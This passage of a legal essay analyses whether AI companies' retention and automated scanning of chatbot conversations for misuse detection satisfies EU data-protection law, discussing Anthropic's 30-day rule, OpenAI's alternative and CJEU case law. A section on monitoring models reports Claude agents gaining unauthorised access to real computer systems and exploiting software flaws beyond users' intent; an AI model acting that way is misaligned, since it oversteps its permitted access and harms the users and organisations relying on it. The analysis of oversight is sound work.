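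Szpunar's objection to the operators' freedom of choice concerned a law that failed to set limits. Under the GDPR, a company is expected to decide what data it needs and then to prove that it needs them, so an AI company doesn't violate the GDPR merely by choosing its own retention periods. But a similar concern applies, because a regulator can't test whether data are necessary if the company may redefine its needs at any time. A policy that lists the data, the reasons for an extension and a final date would be much easier to defend than one that promises to keep data for as long as necessary.

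The judgment in *Académie Fiscale* could clarify how much weight the Court gives to preventing misuse. If the Court treats misuse like crime in general, operators will be able to retain revealing data about everyone only if the Court also accepts Szpunar's separation test. If it gives more weight to preventing serious fraud or attacks on a network, operators may have more freedom to retain such data. The case concerns a Belgian law on telephone and internet operators, but lawyers for AI companies and for their users would both rely on the judgment because no other ruling would be as close to their dispute.

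## Whether safety monitoring requires keeping every conversation

Germany lost *SpaceNet* because its law required records to be kept about nearly everyone, though very few of them had any link to crime. An AI company that keeps all conversations for a few weeks faces the same objection and has to show that nothing less intrusive would find the few people it is looking for. Anthropic has argued this point in more detail than most companies, because in June 2026 it had to tell some business customers that it would start storing conversations it had promised not to keep.

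Under a rule that took effect on 9 June, Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of every prompt and output from its "covered models". These are models whose advances in areas such as cybersecurity or scientific reasoning it considers big enough to create new risks. By late November the list contained three versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and three of Claude Fable, which is generally available. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, which had to accept storage or do without the newest models. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

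The rule has some limits. A business can turn on storage in one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others. If it buys the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored data stay in that cloud. Anthropic restricts and logs its reviewers' access, and it lets eligible customers add their own encryption keys. Each conversation is deleted automatically after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

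Anthropic's wording is looser than these limits suggest. Its list of covered models gives 30 days as a minimum. The original version of the rule, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, cited "trust and safety purposes" as the reason for storage, and the current version refers to "our safety work". A court would want a maximum period and a narrower purpose, so it would have to look at the reasons Anthropic gives for the rule.

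### The argument for 30 days

Those reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The newest models can do more harm in the wrong hands than earlier ones.
2. Some serious misuse becomes visible only across many requests.
3. Finding it requires stored requests.
4. Thirty days of storage is enough.

Since nobody knows in advance which requests will turn out to belong to a pattern, Anthropic concludes that it has to keep them all.

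The rule should pass the suitability step easily, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes in detail an espionage operation that had targeted or planned to target more than 20 organisations. Investigators could hardly have reconstructed those plans without records of what the operators had asked Claude to do. Whether the storage is necessary is harder to settle, and the evidence for that differs from one premise to the next.

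The report gives good evidence that AI models can help people do serious harm. The attackers included state-backed groups and lone individuals, and Anthropic concludes that one person can now run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. But all the cyberattacks in the report involved Anthropic's less capable models, which businesses can still use with zero data retention. Only one case of misuse in the report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

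The facts Anthropic has given about misuse so far mostly concern models the rule does not cover. Anthropic can explain this. It designated the first covered models in June, so they were on the list for less than three months of the reporting period, and it says their extra safeguards made them much less useful to attackers. More capable models also plausibly carry more risk even before anyone has caused a disaster with one. But the EDPS's necessity toolkit calls for verifiable facts about the problem, and the report does not show that misuse is concentrated on the covered models.

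### Misuse spread over many requests

The second premise is the best supported. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Large extortion or espionage campaigns may also consist of steps that look like ordinary technical work. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a similar example of a person asking about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from the company's own security staff.

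OpenAI agrees that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, although it was promoting a product that lets customers avoid storage by the provider. In an earlier report on misuse, quoted by Gizmodo, it said that it looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". The two competitors' agreement about the problem carries some weight because they disagree about the remedy, though both sell monitoring as part of their service.

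A chatbot usually receives the earlier part of a conversation along with each new message, so a classifier that checks the latest request can often check the rest of the chat too. It cannot connect requests made in separate conversations or from different accounts. Storing conversations therefore helps most against people who divide their work this way, as careful attackers have good reason to do.

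It is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. This figure is more useful than a total for all bans because it at least concerns one of the harms that the rule is meant to prevent. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, but does not report how many it could have found by checking each conversation separately. The bans also came before the June rule, so they may show what Anthropic can do with conversations it already stored, but they provide little evidence of what it gained by extending storage to businesses that had zero data retention.

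Stolen accounts are the best reason for including those businesses. A criminal who steals a trustworthy bank's login details can use the model in the bank's name. In one case in the misuse report, attackers used a stolen access key against other organisations for about three weeks, long enough for stored requests to show a change from the account's normal activity.

### Who has to store the requests

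The third premise is partly right. A system needs some record of last week's request to compare it with today's. Anthropic says effective detection needs storage "for a meaningful period of time". But needing a record does not show that the provider must hold it, or that the provider's employees must be able to read it.

Ten weeks after the rule took effect, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. A business either keeps its conversations on infrastructure it controls or has OpenAI store them encrypted, with the business controlling the keys. Software looks for patterns across the conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The business can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's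 rule.

Anthropic then announced something similar, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and by late November had opened it for public testing. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's or the cloud provider's automated systems analyse them. Alerts go to the customer's security team and contain no prompts or responses. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers.

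These systems undermine Anthropic's claim that it must hold readable copies of its business customers' conversations, but they support its claim that somebody must store them, because both systems depend on stored text. *Meta Platforms* asks whether a less intrusive measure would work "just as effectively". A judge applying that test could now consider an alternative designed by Anthropic, the company defending the rule.

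That alternative is still new, and neither company has published figures on how much misuse its system catches. OpenAI also reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention. In June, Anthropic could reasonably have said that no tested alternative existed. That defence will weaken if customer-held storage works at scale.

Anthropic also lets eligible businesses use the Fable models for their own internal work with zero data retention until the new system is ready for them. This exception is awkward for Anthropic's argument, because it would leave a gap if detecting serious misuse required keeping everyone's requests. Anthropic can answer that it chooses these customers, that the arrangement is temporary, and that it can end the arrangement after misuse. Real-time classifiers also still check these customers' traffic. This answer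 is sensible, but it means that a company can sometimes manage risk by selecting customers instead of storing all their conversations.

### Why 30 days

Published evidence gives the least support to the choice of 30 days. Attackers used the stolen key for three weeks, which fits within a 30-day window, and a company that kept only three days of data might not have seen the whole pattern. Other attacks in the same report were much faster. One group went from first access to large-scale theft within hours in one case, and in another took about three hours to turn a single stolen credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems. In such cases, fast detection matters more than a long archive. An Anthropic employee quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said that anomalies are easier to spot over hours or days of behaviour.

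A patient attacker could also wait more than 30 days between steps, so the period is a compromise. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind it. Its new system analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company does not give the window's length.

Anthropic could test whether it needs the full retention period by rerunning its detection systems on only the last three, seven or fourteen days of conversations and counting the confirmed cases it would have missed. In a hypothetical example, the systems find 200 cases with 30 days of conversations and 190 with seven, so keeping everyone's conversations for the extra 23 days finds ten more cases. A court could then consider how serious those ten were. The longer period would be hard to justify if they were all attempts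 to sell fake followers, but could be justified if even one was an attack on a hospital.

According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote an internal report in March 2026 on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. In May it said that a major project to change retention for certain future models was under way, based partly on that analysis. Anthropic has not published the report, which would be the most relevant evidence in a dispute about the rule if it compared different retention periods. Channel Insider quotes a later risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it expected customers to dislike it, but it could still be wrong about how much data it needs to store.

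### Less intrusive alternatives

In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system designed to find patterns in how people use Claude without having analysts read individual conversations. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and analysts see the remaining descriptions. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

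Clio also revealed abuse by a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. In early 2025 Anthropic described a related method for AI agents that operate a computer, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. The company's roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

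Aggregate analysis reduces what employees see more than what a company stores. Clio shows that employees can learn a lot without reading everyone's chats, but the system still has to process those chats, and it can group only conversations that have been kept. To act on a suspicious group, an investigator must also be able to trace the summary back to the accounts.

The table compares Clio and the other main alternatives with keeping every conversation in readable form for 30 days.

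| Alternative | Does it work as well? | How much less does it intrude? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning each request without storing it | Yes, if the request or chat is harmful by itself; poorly for misuse spread over separate chats or accounts | Much less: software still processes the text but leaves no copy |
| Keeping only flagged conversations | Better than scanning alone, but the harmless-looking parts of a pattern disappear | Much less for most users; people flagged by mistake see little benefit |
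| Keeping derived features, such as topics, scores or numerical fingerprints of the text | Probably well for repeated, similar requests; poorly for checking whether an alarm is correct | Somewhat less: features linked to an account are still personal data |
| Freezing an account's data on suspicion | Well for misuse that continues after the first warning; it cannot recover what the company has already deleted | Much less: only accounts under suspicion are affected |
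| Encrypted storage that only automated systems can read | Possibly almost as well for detection, but without published results so far | Less: employees cannot read the text, but all of it still exists |
| Storage only for risky models or uses | Yes for the risks it covers, if the company selects them correctly | Depends on how many people use those models |
| Aggregate analysis, such as Clio | Well for discovering new patterns; it needs another step to find the people responsible | Less for people reading the results; the system still needs the conversations |

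No single alternative clearly does everything that full storage does, but a company can combine several, and the necessity test should compare the company's retention rule with the best combination. The company could scan every request, keep numerical fingerprints of the text for 30 days and the text itself for three, and stop deleting an account's remaining text as soon as a pattern appears. Hundreds of versions of the same request would leave hundreds of similar fingerprints. The nurse in Lyon, who asked one question about painkillers, would leave very little after three days.

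This combination also has drawbacks. If the fingerprints triggered an alert on day 20, a reviewer could no longer read the early messages and might be unable to clear an innocent user. A skilled person can reconstruct part of the original text from some numerical fingerprints, so a company could not treat them as anonymous. The combination would probably miss a few cases that full storage would find. Whether it counts as an equally effective alternative depends on how strictly a court interprets "just as effectively" and on the missing figures about older conversations.

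Moving storage to the customer creates a problem when the customer is the offender. A bank's security team will want to know if a thief has stolen the bank's password, but an alert is much less useful if it goes to the offender. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, and its announcement does not explain how it would respond if the customer ignored them. Checking customers before they join would reduce this risk, but a company can't check millions of consumers as thoroughly.

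Storing conversations in an employer's own cloud may protect the employer's privacy more than that of the employees typing the prompts. If a hospital stored a nurse's conversations this way, Anthropic's staff could not read them, but the hospital might. A nurse who asked a chatbot about her own depression could well prefer that a distant company held the text. The hospital would have to justify reading it under the Strasbourg Court's factors for monitoring at work. Encryption that also kept out the hospital's managers would protect her better but make alerts harder to investigate.

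Consumers currently have neither system. They have no company cloud in which to keep their conversations, and an abuser who controlled the only key could refuse to let the software use it. A provider could instead store consumer chats so that only its automated systems can read them unless two people approve human access. The full text would remain on the provider's servers, and *SpaceNet* held that strict access rules do not justify storage. But a judge applying the GDPR would probably give this design some weight in the final balancing, because it reduces the risk that employees will read or misuse the text.

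Most consumer chats stay in a history that the user wants to keep, so the provider does not need a separate safety copy while a chat remains there. The necessity test matters more when the user deletes the chat or chooses a temporary one. A short delay before final deletion is justified because an abuser could otherwise destroy the evidence with one click. But a provider that keeps these chats for 30 days would still have to explain why it needs that long to notice a problem in a chat that its classifiers checked when the user wrote it.

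### Whether choosing by model is targeting

Anthropic could call its rule targeted because it does not cover every Claude model. Targeted retention of telephone data can cover everyone who uses a phone at an airport, because an attack there could do great damage even if crime is usually rare. Misuse of a very capable model could also do great damage, even if it is rare. The comparison would also answer the objection that Anthropic has found little misuse of these models so far, since a place can be worth protecting before anyone attacks it.

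The comparison becomes weaker as more people use the covered models, because a rule that starts as targeted storage can become general storage without any change in its wording. Anthropic added new models to the list in June, August and November 2026, and Fable is open to all of Anthropic's commercial customers. If each new generation joins the list while older models go out of use, most conversations will eventually take place on covered models. Critics make the same complaint about the areas that Belgium's data retention law selects.

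The criteria also need to be objective. Anthropic says it "may" designate a model that crosses capability thresholds, which leaves the decision largely to the company. It could make the criteria easier to check by publishing the test results that led to each designation and by removing models from the list when better safeguards or newer evidence reduce the risk. Nothing on the list suggests that it has removed any so far.

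Choosing which conversations to keep by use would be more precise than choosing by model. A hospital that uses Fable to summarise meetings poses little risk of a cyberattack, while a new account that spends all day probing computer systems may deserve closer attention. The company could use its real-time classifiers to distinguish between such uses and store conversations only from the risky areas. This would protect most users better, but attackers would try to disguise their work as meeting summaries. The approach would also require inspecting and sorting everyone's conversations, though a provider that runs classifiers already does this.

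The June rule offers businesses a useful compromise by letting them choose for each workspace whether to accept storage. A law firm could use a covered model for software development, accept storage there, and keep its client files in a workspace with zero data retention and a less powerful model. Consumers do not have that choice, and the rule does not make storage more targeted for them, because Anthropic stores their conversations whichever model they use.

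### National security and other weighty aims

A company that fears state espionage or biological weapons may want to rely on national security, the only exception that has allowed states to keep everyone's traffic and location data. Anthropic's misuse report supports this argument somewhat, since it describes an operation, apparently linked to Russia, against European governments and military targets.

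The exception still does not fit a company. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone. A government's order must also be temporary and open to independent review. Anthropic has no power to make such an order, and no independent body has to approve its retention periods in advance. If it could claim the exception, it would have the widest power in the Court's ranking without the conditions under which the Court accepted that power. The Court also held in *Meta Platforms* that even ordinary crime prevention is, in principle, outside a private company's legitimate interests.

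The seriousness of the harm still matters under the GDPR. A company can rely on its interest in preventing attackers from using its service, and on the interests of the people they would hurt. The EU's AI Act supports this because it treats help with biological weapons and powerful cyberattacks as possible systemic risks. These interests should weigh much more in the final balancing than the wish to remove spam. But the company must still show that it needs the data, and these interests justify only the storage that serves them. If Anthropic kept a chat for 30 days to prevent espionage, it would need a separate reason to use that chat against someone who resold an account.

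A biological attack kills the same number of people whoever failed to prevent it, which is a good reason to let a company that notices the danger first act on real warnings without waiting for a law. It is a weaker reason to store the conversations of people about whom there is no warning, because the company would then be deciding how much privacy a whole population should give up for security. If a government believes the danger requires such storage, it can propose a law, which the courts can test. The pending *Académie Fiscale* case may clarify how much freedom such a law could leave to the companies that store the data.

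### Monitoring the model instead of the user

Much of this argument changes when the company is looking for its own model's mistakes. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Pogorelec notes that the new customer-held system is also meant to catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database.

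A company can measure how often a model fails without keeping every conversation. Suppose an agent goes wrong in one task out of 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, since the chance of seeing none is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company could replace the account names in the sample with random codes and delete its records of all other tasks. If failures happen once in ten million tasks, the same method needs a sample of 30 million, which for many services would be close to storing everything. Rare failures therefore give a company a better argument for storing more conversations, but no reason to keep the account names.

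Stopping a dangerous agent, unlike counting failures, requires software that detects the problem while the agent is working. A month-old archive comes too late. Once the software raises an alarm, the company can preserve the record of that task for its engineers. If an agent broke into a server, the user's instructions can show whether it disobeyed the user or did what the user asked. The user's identity is relevant mainly if the user asked for the break-in.

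Anthropic can also study its models without using customers' conversations. In its roadmap, it aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by employees and models. The employees have privacy rights too, but they know about the monitoring and work with some of the most powerful models available. These records can't reveal every failure that occurs in a hospital or a bank. To find those failures, a company could ask customers to report incidents or volunteer their logs and, if that is not enough, store a sample of conversations without names. Keeping every user's conversations under their account for 30 days goes further than this purpose requires.

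## How long conversations and risk scores may be kept

Anthropic can keep a deleted conversation for two years instead of 30 days if it has been flagged, and can keep its risk score for seven years. European law has a general principle, called storage limitation, and several judgments in which courts found that an organisation had kept data too long, but it has no list of permitted periods to compare these figures with.

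### What storage limitation requires

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. It may keep the data longer for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. The organisation chooses the period itself, but it must be able to prove that it needs that long. It must also tell people the period or, if it can't specify one, the criteria it will use to decide.

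An organisation can comply with limits on retention by deleting personal data or anonymising them. Anthropic reserves the right to "anonymize or de-identify" personal data for research or statistics and then keep them longer. Of these two methods, only anonymising takes data outside the GDPR, because a chat with the name removed can still identify its writer.

Courts reviewing a retention period ask whether its length is linked to the purpose of storing the data. They also consider whether the rules distinguish between people who pose different risks, whether anyone regularly checks that the data are still useful, and whether a person has a real chance of getting the data deleted.

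### Police records without an end date

Fergus Gaughran pleaded guilty to drink-driving in Northern Ireland in 2008. A court fined him and banned him from driving for a year. In 2013 his conviction became "spent", so he no longer had to disclose it in most situations. According to Irish Legal News' *PSNI’s indefinite retention of personal data breached rights of man*, the police destroyed his DNA sample in 2015 at his request but kept his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely.

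In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that indefinitely keeping the DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph of a man convicted of drink-driving violated his right to private life. The court ruled this way not only because of the length of storage, but also because the British rules took no account of how serious an offence was and let the police delete a record only in exceptional circumstances. It had earlier accepted German rules that let the police keep the DNA profiles of serious or repeat offenders indefinitely, because the authorities had to check at least every ten years whether they still needed them. It had rejected a 40-year period in France for a man with a minor conviction who could not ask for deletion.

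The British government argued that the more data the police kept, the more crime they could prevent. The court replied that this reasoning would justify storing information about the whole population. The government also pointed out that many convicted people reoffend within a year or two, but this is weak support for keeping every convicted person's records for life.

The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *NG v Direktor na Glavna direktsia ‘Natsionalna politsia’* (2024). A Bulgarian court had given a man a one-year suspended sentence for failing to tell the truth as a witness. Bulgarian law later erased the conviction because he had committed no further offence, but the police meant to keep his fingerprints, photograph, DNA sample and criminal history until he died.

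The Court accepted that old records can help solve later crimes and clear people of suspicion. It did not require a date for automatic deletion. But people with convictions "do not all present the same degree of risk", so the police could not keep everyone's records until death. They had to check periodically whether they still needed each record and delete it if they did not. Years without a new offence could be a reason to delete a record sooner.

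Both cases concerned police forces, and *NG* applied a directive on police data instead of the GDPR. However, the directive limits storage in almost the same words as Article 5(1)(e), and the Court made its point about differing risk before turning to the stricter rules for DNA and fingerprints. An AI company's flags can cover conduct from spam to weapons, a range at least as wide as that of a police register.

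### Debt records and advertising data

The ruling closest to safety monitoring concerns SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. German courts had released two people from their remaining debts, and the public insolvency register showed this for six months. SCHUFA copied such entries and kept them for three years, relying on legitimate interests. In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the agency could not keep them after the register had deleted them. A discharge helps a person return to economic life, and an entry that lenders count against that person makes this harder.

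Under *Meta Platforms*, necessity and the final weighing of interests are separate conditions. In *SCHUFA* the Court held that they merge when the question is how long data may be stored, because deciding whether a shorter period would do already requires a judge to weigh the interests on both sides. A company might miss one repeat offender in twenty by keeping flagged chats for six months instead of two years, but that alone doesn't justify the longer period. A judge has to weigh the missed offender against the privacy of everyone whose chats the company would keep for another 18 months. The Court added that the requirements become stricter the longer the data is stored.

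SCHUFA's three-year retention period came from an industry code that the data protection authority had approved. The Court gave the code no weight because a code cannot change the GDPR's conditions. AI companies likewise could not make a seven-year period lawful by agreeing on it among themselves.

The six-month limit does not carry over to chatbots, because it rests on the German legislature's decision about how long the public should be able to see a discharge from debt, and no legislature has made a similar decision about chatbot abuse. German judges have also declined to apply the limit to other credit data. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice held that credit agencies may keep records of unpaid bills for up to three years after the customer settles them, according to Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026). The court reasoned that these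 records exist to inform lenders, while the insolvency register's deletion rule exists to give debtors a fresh start.

heise online's *Credit data storage* reports that the German court accepted standard periods if they leave enough room for individual circumstances. The court approved of a new industry code that cuts the three years to 18 months for someone who had a single unpaid claim, if the agency learns within 100 days that the person has paid and there are no other negative entries. A company can therefore have a default period, but it needs exceptions for people for whom the default is too harsh.

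Setting no limit at all is riskier. Max Schrems complained that Meta had used data about his sexual orientation to choose the advertisements he saw. In *Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that a social network may not use all the data it has collected for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. Pinsent Masons' *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media networks* quotes the Court as calling unlimited storage for this purpose "a disproportionate interference" in users' rights. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch notes that the Court imposed this ban itself instead of leaving the balancing to national judges.

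Preventing an attack is a much more important aim than selling advertisements, so a court would probably accept longer storage for safety. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps banned content. Its published criteria partly address this, but the company would have to show that applying them leads to deletion at some point.

### The reasons for long periods

Anthropic does not explain on its retention pages why it chose periods of two and seven years. It likely did so to allow for slow investigations, identify repeat offenders, handle legal claims and improve its classifiers.

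Investigations can take months, especially if a victim reports the harm late or the offender used several accounts. This justifies keeping a conversation while somebody is investigating it. It is a weaker reason to keep flagged conversations that nobody is investigating, though an old conversation can become important when a new one reveals a pattern. If investigators regularly need conversations more than six or twelve months old in serious cases, keeping those for two years may be reasonable.

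The best argument for keeping records for a long time is that they help a company recognise repeat offenders. How long to keep them depends on how soon banned people come back, which the company can measure from the people it has already banned twice. If nearly all of them return within a year, as may well be the case, keeping records for seven years instead of one would catch almost nobody else. To recognise someone who returns, the company needs an identifier, such as an email address, and a note of the reason for the ban, while the risk score a classifier gave to an old conversation adds little.

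The GDPR lets a company refuse to delete data it needs for legal claims, such as a user's lawsuit over a closed account or a victim's lawsuit against the company. Most contract claims expire after three years in Germany, counted from the end of a calendar year, after five years in France and after six in England. Anthropic's seven-year period for risk scores could be a six-year limit with a margin added, although Anthropic has not said so. But a company would need the conversation to defend a ban, and Anthropic deletes the conversation before the score. A lawsuit is also unlikely for most flagged chats, and if a remote risk were enough, any business could keep all its customer data until the last possible claim had expired.

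Improving a classifier requires examples, so this reason supports keeping the text of conversations for a time, but not keeping a score after its text has been deleted. The ruling in *Case C-77/21* (2022), usually called *Digi*, shows how that time is limited. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault and forgot to delete the copy. A hacker looking for security flaws found the database more than a year later. The Court of Justice accepted that a company may reuse customer data to run tests and correct errors if this is compatible with the original purpose, but the company may keep the copy only until that work is finished. By analogy, an AI company could keep flagged chats in a training set while it builds and checks a classifier. It would then have to delete them or show why the next version needs them too.

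### Three flagged users

Anthropic's published retention periods are the same for flagged conversations that pose very different risks. For example, a classifier might flag three people's conversations on the same day in December 2026. One man has asked in several chats how to make a nerve agent and release it in a railway station, and a reviewer confirms the threat. The nurse in Lyon has asked about lethal doses of a painkiller, and a reviewer clears her. A student has asked for forty fake restaurant reviews, which breaks the rules but endangers nobody.

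Two years seems a modest retention period in the man's case, because the possible harm is enormous, an investigation may still be running, and he may try again from another account. Keeping a short record of the reviewer's findings for as long as seven years might be acceptable, provided the company regularly checked whether it still needed the record.

The company kept the nurse's chat to find out whether she had broken the rules, and a reviewer found that she had not. The chat is still useful for training the classifier to avoid false alarms, but it would be just as useful if it were not linked to her account. The company might also keep a note that she was cleared, so that her next question about doses does not raise the same alarm. She would probably welcome the note, but it would not need to include the original score.

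In the student's case, the company needs enough time to hear an appeal and to notice whether the fake reviews become a habit. If it kept the student's score for as long as the man's, it would ignore the difference in risk that decided *NG*.

No single period suits all three people. Anthropic says it keeps flagged conversations for "up to" two years and their risk scores for "up to" seven, which lets it delete some earlier. A regulator could ask to see the internal rules for early deletion. Without such rules, each maximum in practice applies to everyone. The periods in the table below would fit the courts' reasoning better, though no court has set them.

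| Result of the flag | Text of the conversation | Record linked to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, grave threat | Up to two years, or longer while a case is open | The reviewer's finding, with a yearly check and a final date |
| Confirmed, minor breach | About six months, or until an appeal ends | 12 to 18 months, if no further breach follows |
| Cleared | Normal deletion | None, or a note that a reviewer cleared the user |
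| Never reviewed | A few months | None after the text has gone |

The case in the last row could affect the most people, because a company with millions of users may not have enough staff to read every flagged chat. If the company treated unreviewed flags as confirmed, it would apply the longest storage period to the people it knows least about.

### A score without its text

When Anthropic deletes a flagged text after two years, the score can remain for another five. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. If the nurse discovered a high score under her name in 2031, she could object that it was wrong, but neither she nor the company could check because the text would be gone. While a company verifies disputed data, the GDPR generally bars it from using them without the person's consent, but here the company could never complete the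 verification.

The company keeps the score to judge what kind of user she is, and the score may be badly wrong for that purpose, though the company might reply that it accurately records what the classifier produced in 2026. The score also becomes less useful with age, because by 2033 the company will probably have replaced the classifier several times, and a newer one can't assess a text that no longer exists.

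A better defence is that the police keep records of convictions long after the evidence has gone. But a conviction follows a trial at which the accused could answer that evidence, whereas a risk score is a program's estimate that the user may never have heard of.

Keeping the text for seven years as well would let the nurse contest the score, but it would make the intrusion worse. The company could instead delete the score together with the text. If it needs a longer record of a serious case, it could replace the score with a short written finding while the text still exists, have a person confirm it and give the user a chance to respond. Telling a dangerous user about the finding might hamper an investigation, so the company would need to delay the notice in some cases. Those cases involve few people and do not justify keeping unconfirmed scores about everyone else.

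### Logs that the AI Act requires

Other laws can require a company to keep data it would prefer to delete. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

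An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. A hospital that used a similar model to decide which emergency patients to treat first would be using a high-risk system and would have to keep its logs for six months. The Act requires those logs to record events that help to trace risks and check how the system works, which does not necessarily mean the full text of every exchange or the name of every user. Six months is also far shorter than two or seven years, so an AI company could not use this rule to defend either period.

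### The order to preserve deleted chats

In May 2025 a US judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. OpenAI asked her to reconsider or narrow the order, and she refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

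A US court order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI would have needed another legal ground to comply with the order in Europe, most likely its legitimate interest in obeying a court with power over it. European users could have objected that the order covered everyone's deleted chats for a civil dispute that involved almost none of them.

In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue preserving output from certain accounts. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*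 (2025), OpenAI said the newspaper was still demanding user data from April to September 2025.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). By early November the court had not ruled on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Chats that users deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore still exist.

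A company that fears such accusations has a reason to delete less. The GDPR lets it preserve what a real dispute requires, but not everyone's conversations just because somebody might sue. The order also shows that users can't fully rely on a promise to delete data later, because a court may first order the company to keep it. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention.

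## Automated scanning, false alarms and human review

A company that deleted every conversation seconds after answering would avoid most objections to storage, but it could still run a classifier on each one first. Unless the classifier flagged the Lyon nurse's question, nobody would see it and no copy would remain. The scan could still affect her privacy, although this is not obvious. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found that a similar search of telephone and internet records seriously interfered with people's rights.

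### Scanning as a separate interference

*La Quadrature du Net I*, the 2020 judgment that allowed temporary storage for national security, also dealt with a French power to search for signs of terrorism. Telephone and internet companies checked all their customers' traffic and location data against search parameters set by the intelligence services. The authorities did not learn anyone's name at that stage.

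The Court held that this analysis interfered with rights whether or not the authorities later collected data about the people it picked out. It called the interference particularly serious because the analysis covered everyone, including people without even an indirect link to terrorism. A state may therefore order such analysis only under the conditions that apply to storing everyone's records for national security. The criteria used must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. A human must re-examine every match before the authorities act against anyone. The authorities must also tell anyone they identify for closer analysis, once doing so no longer endangers their work.

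According to a 2021 legal assessment from the German Bundestag, this ruling does not necessarily exclude automated analysis to counter other serious and specific threats. In 2022 the Court accepted one such analysis of airline passenger data.

The comparison with a chatbot is weaker in one respect, because the model has to process the nurse's words anyway and running a classifier on them shows them to nobody new. But the classifier assesses her as a possible offender, and its result determines whether a person will read what she wrote. Scanning that stores no data unless it flags something is about the mildest form of universal monitoring possible, but the company still has to justify it under the GDPR.

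### Screening airline passengers

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with the itinerary, contact details, and payment and baggage information. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a special unit in each member state for all flights into or out of the EU. Before passengers land, the unit's computers compare the records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, which led to the CJEU's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

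The Court described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance of everyone who flies. It upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly. The authorities may compare records only with databases of wanted people and objects, so they cannot search whatever data the intelligence services hold. They may screen all flights within the EU only during a terrorist threat. At other times, they may screen only selected routes or airports. According to the EDPB's (2025) summary of the ruling, the system may serve only to fight terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel, and states may not keep every passenger's data for the full five years set out in the directive.

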